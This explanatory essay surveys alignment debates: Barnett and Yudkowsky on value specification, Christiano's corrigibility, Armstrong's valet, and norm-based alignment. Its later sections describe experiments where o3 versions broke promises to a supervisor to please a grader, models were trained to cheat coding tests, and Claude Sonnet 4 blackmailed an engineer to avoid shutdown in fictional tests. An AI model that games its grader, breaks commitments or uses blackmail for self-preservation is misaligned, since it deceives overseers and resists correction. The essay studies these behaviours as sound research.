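Yudkowsky replied under Barnett's post that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting human judgements. In his view, the complexity of wishes matters because designers have to get all of it into what the machine wants. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine. The machine would need bearings if anyone could build one, but improving them is no reason to expect success.

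Barnett replied that he had not made the claim Yudkowsky was attacking. His argument was about a usable function that exists before superintelligence, and he had explicitly said that MIRI never expected advanced AI to misunderstand people.

Another participant summarized the disagreement as follows: MIRI argues that human values are a small target, so a machine is unlikely to end up caring about them by chance, while Barnett argues that designers can now describe the target very briefly, by telling the machine to ask GPT what is good. Barnett called this summary reasonably accurate. A critic objected that "phone a random person and ask what's good" is just as brief, and nobody thinks that instruction solves alignment. A defender of Barnett's view replied that a stranger on the phone would lack context and be far too slow to consult about every decision, whereas a language model could be part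 of the machine and follow its reasoning.

Making the right goal easier to describe may not help if wrong goals become easier to describe too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it takes 100 bits to pick out "what the user wants" inside a machine's model of the world, and 95 bits to pick out "what the user will approve of". If each extra bit halves the chance that training finds a goal, training is 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32, times as likely to find the approval goal. A better model of the world might cut the figures to 20 and 15 bits. Both goals would then be much easier to find, but training would still be 32 times as likely to find the approval goal.

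Some people also argued that training corrects beliefs more dependably than it corrects goals. A machine with false beliefs about chemistry makes bad predictions, and the errors show up, but a machine with the wrong goal can predict as well as one with the right goal. Critics replied that developers can penalise bad behaviour as easily as bad predictions. For instance, if a model learns never to lie and developers think some lies are justified, they can train it on those cases.

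People on MIRI's side answered that a machine might behave well in training for the wrong reason. For example, a machine that wants to calculate digits of pi, and believes that pleasing its programmers will help it do so, would act just like a machine that wants what they want. Training therefore could not favor one over the other. This is the same problem as inferring people's goals from their choices, except that here the machine's goals are uncertain.

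### What the two sides disagree about

Much of the exchange was about what MIRI researchers had meant years earlier. The positions were closer than the tone suggested:

| Question | Barnett | Yudkowsky and others at MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Will a very capable AI know what people want? | Yes | Yes |
| Does knowing guarantee caring? | No | No |
| Did MIRI treat specifying human values as a hard problem in itself? | Yes | No, the main problem was always getting an AI to pursue them |
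| Does GPT-4's moral judgement make alignment look easier? | Yes | Hardly |

On the third question, Barnett's quotations show that MIRI researchers discussed goal specification at length, and Soares presented it as a separate step. But MIRI researchers also wrote, well before GPT-4, that an AI clever enough to work out the intended goal would still need a reason to pursue it. Barnett says that what MIRI thought ten years earlier matters much less than what it argues now.

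The fourth question depends partly on how good the function has to be. Barnett asks that it match an ordinary person's judgement, and argues that MIRI's essays set no higher standard. That may be enough for a machine that uses the function to check everyday actions, but it may not be for one that searches for the plan with the highest score. If the function badly overrates one plan in a million, people will rarely notice, but a machine that compares ten million plans will find about ten such mistakes and may well choose one of them.

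The dispute also depends on whether models like GPT-4 already care, in the sense used here. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepts that GPT-4 might only predict human morality, but finds it more plausible that its good behaviour generalises in the natural way, as one would expect of a person who behaved well. Another participant asked those who disagreed what evidence they had about a model's motives, but in 2023 there was little evidence on either side.

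### An agent that acts on current wishes

Christiano's approach tries to avoid needing a complete account of human values. In *Corrigibility*, he describes an *act-based* agent, which does what its user wants from it in the short term. People generally want to know what their AI is doing, to be able to correct it and to stay in control, so an agent that acts on their wishes will respect those wishes too. It turns off when the user presses the off switch because she wants it to. The machine in the off-switch game instead turns off because her decision is evidence about its goal, so it may stop deferring once it has learned enough about that goal (the problem of fully updated deference).

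Christiano also expects small errors to shrink. If an assistant has a slightly wrong idea of what its user wants, but knows that she would like it to have a better one, it will help her correct the error. If it designs a successor, it will try to make one that serves her better than it does. He calls this a "broad basin of attraction" because agents that start near the right disposition move towards it. An agent that pursues its own estimate of her long-term values lacks this protection, because even a slight error gives it a reason to resist her.

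Yudkowsky worries that an AI could seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then behave in extreme ways when it reconsiders the principle of corrigibility with greater intelligence. Christiano doubts this because he expects corrigibility to shape how the AI reasons, rather than to be a principle it stops to examine. He gives roughly even odds that anyone will find in advance a clean definition of corrigibility that plays an important role in analysing AI systems.

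### Can short-term wishes protect long-term ones?

The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a different problem in a comment on Evan Hubinger's *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (2019). A person may want to gain resources and stay in control, yet fail to recognise a resource that will matter later, or lose control by accepting a bad argument without noticing. An AI limited to its user's understanding may also be unable to compete with other people's AIs if they have a superhuman grasp of what is useful in the long run.

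The same problem arises on a smaller scale with the takeaway user. She wants a curry on Friday, and she also wants to stop ordering takeaways. Both are current wishes, so an act-based assistant would have to judge which one she would want it to act on.

In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Dai says that when he tries to be corrigible himself, he builds a model of the user, uses it to interpret the request, and balances the request against the user's values while keeping the user in control. He worries that an AI trained on small, safe fragments of tasks would never learn to do this. If told to make money, such an AI might hack into its user's bank without knowing that this was against the user's morals.

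Christiano replied that this would be a failure of competence. The AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hacking because it expected the user to object. He thinks a competent AI would probably avoid the mistake, and an AI that made it could still accept correction. This distinction makes his claim easier to defend but less reassuring, since a corrigible agent could do a lot of harm before anyone corrected it.

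### Armstrong's valet

Stuart Armstrong argues that strong corrigibility needs the knowledge of human values that Christiano hopes to do without. In *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), he imagines a valet whose employer, an ageing billionaire, is deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews. The billionaire asks for the family photo albums but won't have time to look through them all. The valet could change the will by putting flattering or unflattering photos of one grandnephew on top. A good valet would choose a representative selection.

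Armstrong then makes the case harder. The billionaire says he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it if gently coaxed. Should the valet coax him? Or suppose the billionaire is going senile. He wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but misremembers what he was like. Which version of him should be in control? If he wants to leave the money to charity but has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good, almost anything the valet tells him will shape what he comes to value.

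Forbidding methods such as lies and threats would not solve this, because an AI that could talk anyone into anything in an hour's pleasant conversation would not need them. Armstrong concludes that a designer has to define corrigibility by its outcome, comparing what the person ends up believing and valuing with what they ought to believe and value. That requires an account of human values, and an AI with such an account could simply act on it. He still thinks weaker forms of corrigibility could be useful as training wheels.

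Christiano replied that he could ask the AI what it is trying to achieve in the conversation. If it says it is trying to make him believe something, he can tell it to stop. If it gives a misleading answer, further questions are likely to expose an inconsistency unless it tells more and more lies, and an AI that does that is clearly not corrigible. Armstrong answered that an AI can mislead people with true statements. The valet, for example, could truthfully say that he was helping the billionaire write his will. Armstrong also thought the test did little to help in the charity case, in which the AI has to work out the person's preferences.

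Dai then described an AI that is completely honest but has a slightly biased understanding of moral philosophy. It offers to explain the arguments for and against some value, answers every question truthfully, and persuades its user of something wrong. Christiano defines corrigibility by what the current user wants, so the AI now serves the user's changed wishes, and nothing corrects the error in either of them. Dai fears that small errors of this kind could add up.

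Christiano accepted that this could happen. He wants an AI that influences people's values only in ways they want, and does not expect it to eliminate moral error. He also suggested that changes in work, schooling and religion over the last few centuries may have altered people's values more than AI will, without anyone choosing this. The two agreed that protecting against this kind of drift is a separate problem from corrigibility, but disagreed about how urgent it is.

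Christiano's argument is most convincing for simple acts of control, such as pressing an off button or telling an assistant not to lie. Armstrong's is most convincing when people haven't yet formed a preference, as when CoShop's simulated shoppers needed an explanation to decide what they wanted.

### Norms in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the idea that an assistant should aim to satisfy preferences at all. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so preferences change over time and conflict across contexts. When that happens, it is unclear what matching them would mean. A reward function also requires weighing values on a single scale, and people hold some values that they can't weigh that way.

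"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role rather than people's preferences. A narrow system would follow the standards for its task, and a general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. Everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on these standards. For example, some users preferred the flattery of a GPT-4o update that OpenAI later withdrew, but a good assistant does not flatter people into bad decisions.

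Norms also give Armstrong's valet some guidance. He can offer a representative selection of photos without working out which version of the billionaire has the true values. Armstrong could reply that a skilled enough valet might follow every rule of good service and still steer the outcome.

The proposal changes the kind of knowledge an assistant needs more than the amount. A good assistant respects its user's decisions and helps her keep to her plans. These norms conflict on Friday evening, and the assistant has to know the user well to resolve the conflict. People who want different things from the same assistant may also find it hard to agree on norms. And because a system can recite a norm without following it, the proposal does not close the gap between knowing and caring.

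Most research has not yet adopted the proposal. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, which builds on this critique, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with values and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in for them.

### Whom does a model serve?

A model whose goal is to help its users and a model whose goal is to get high scores behave the same way as long as helpful answers get high scores. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by changing what models believe about their *grader*, the automated process that scores their answers during reinforcement learning.

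Researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. To give a version a new belief, they trained it on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides and news articles. The documents for one copy described the grader as preferring one way of writing Python code and users as preferring another, and those for a second copy swapped the two preferences.

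The difference between the copies shows whose side the model takes:

gap = rate(style A when the grader wants A and users want B) − rate(style A when the grader wants B and users want A)

If the first copy uses style A in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A negative gap would mean the model's choices favoured users. The researchers gave the grader and users opposing preferences because a model that learned only what the grader liked might infer that users liked it too. They used documents because a model might recognise an instruction in the prompt as a test.

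The styles were trivial choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 chose the grader's preferred style more than earlier ones did, whether the competing preference came from users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Their choices between the other parties' styles changed much less.

Højmark and colleagues then tried something more serious. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a particular editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using it. These are the rates at which models broke the promise:

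| Version of o3 | Grader wants the task finished, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken the promise about as often before it read any of the documents, so believing that the grader wanted the task finished barely changed its behaviour. Believing that the grader wanted honesty made it keep its word, even though it also believed that the company's leaders wanted the opposite. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as a striking example, the model recalled that leadership regarded a broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would check only whether the code worked, and then made the promise and broke it.

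Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately trained two other models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. In a comparison of coding styles, the average gap in the grader's favour rose after this training from 33 points to 86 for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 points to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please one party. It generally identified the right party, but the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader on three of four tests. The o3 results also come from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and training on the documents may have changed more than the models' beliefs.

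The experiment favours Yudkowsky's side on motivation. The late version could state what its developers wanted and act against it, and its good behaviour depended on what it thought would score well. This also counts against Barnett's expectation that good behaviour will generalise naturally, but not against his claim about specification, because the model understood what honesty required. These versions had no safety training, so the experiment doesn't show that such training can't make a model care. It does suggest a danger for Christiano's proposal, because a model like this might accept correction only while it believed that doing so would earn a high score.

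### How far value training carries over

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied what safety training can add. Their tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could pursue its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. The researchers then trained copies of it on different sets of examples:

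| What the examples showed | Amount of text | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| An AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more explanation of its ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| An AI advising a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The last result is the most surprising, because those examples differ most from the tests. In the examples, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, whereas in the tests the AI has to act. The advice examples also produced the best overall score on a separate, broader assessment of misbehaviour. Training directly on cases like the tests was less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never used blackmail, but it misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those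 in its training.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should think and behave) and on stories about AIs that behave well. This training reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. They also found that improvements of this kind lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These findings partly meet the demand of Barnett's critics for a specific way to use a model's moral knowledge to make AI safer. Claude's judgement about values helped to change how the trained model acted. Claude drafted the advice examples and then rewrote them to fit the constitution better. Without the rewriting step, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of tests instead of 1%.

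The weaker results favour the sceptics. Thousands of examples of good behaviour had little effect when they lacked good reasons, and a model could score well on one test but still have problems elsewhere. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents they were trained on beforehand. Good examples alone therefore do not determine what a model learns to value, though developers can influence it by choosing the documents.

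One can accept much of what both sides say. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, judges most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but still considers the problem unsolved.

Kutasov and colleagues measured what their models did, and a model that behaved well only to please a grader might have passed the same tests. Højmark and colleagues' method could help check for this. A researcher could take versions of a model from before and after training on the advice examples, give copies of each version opposite beliefs about what the grader wants, and see whether the copies behave more alike after training. If they did, the model's honesty would depend less on what it believed the grader wanted.
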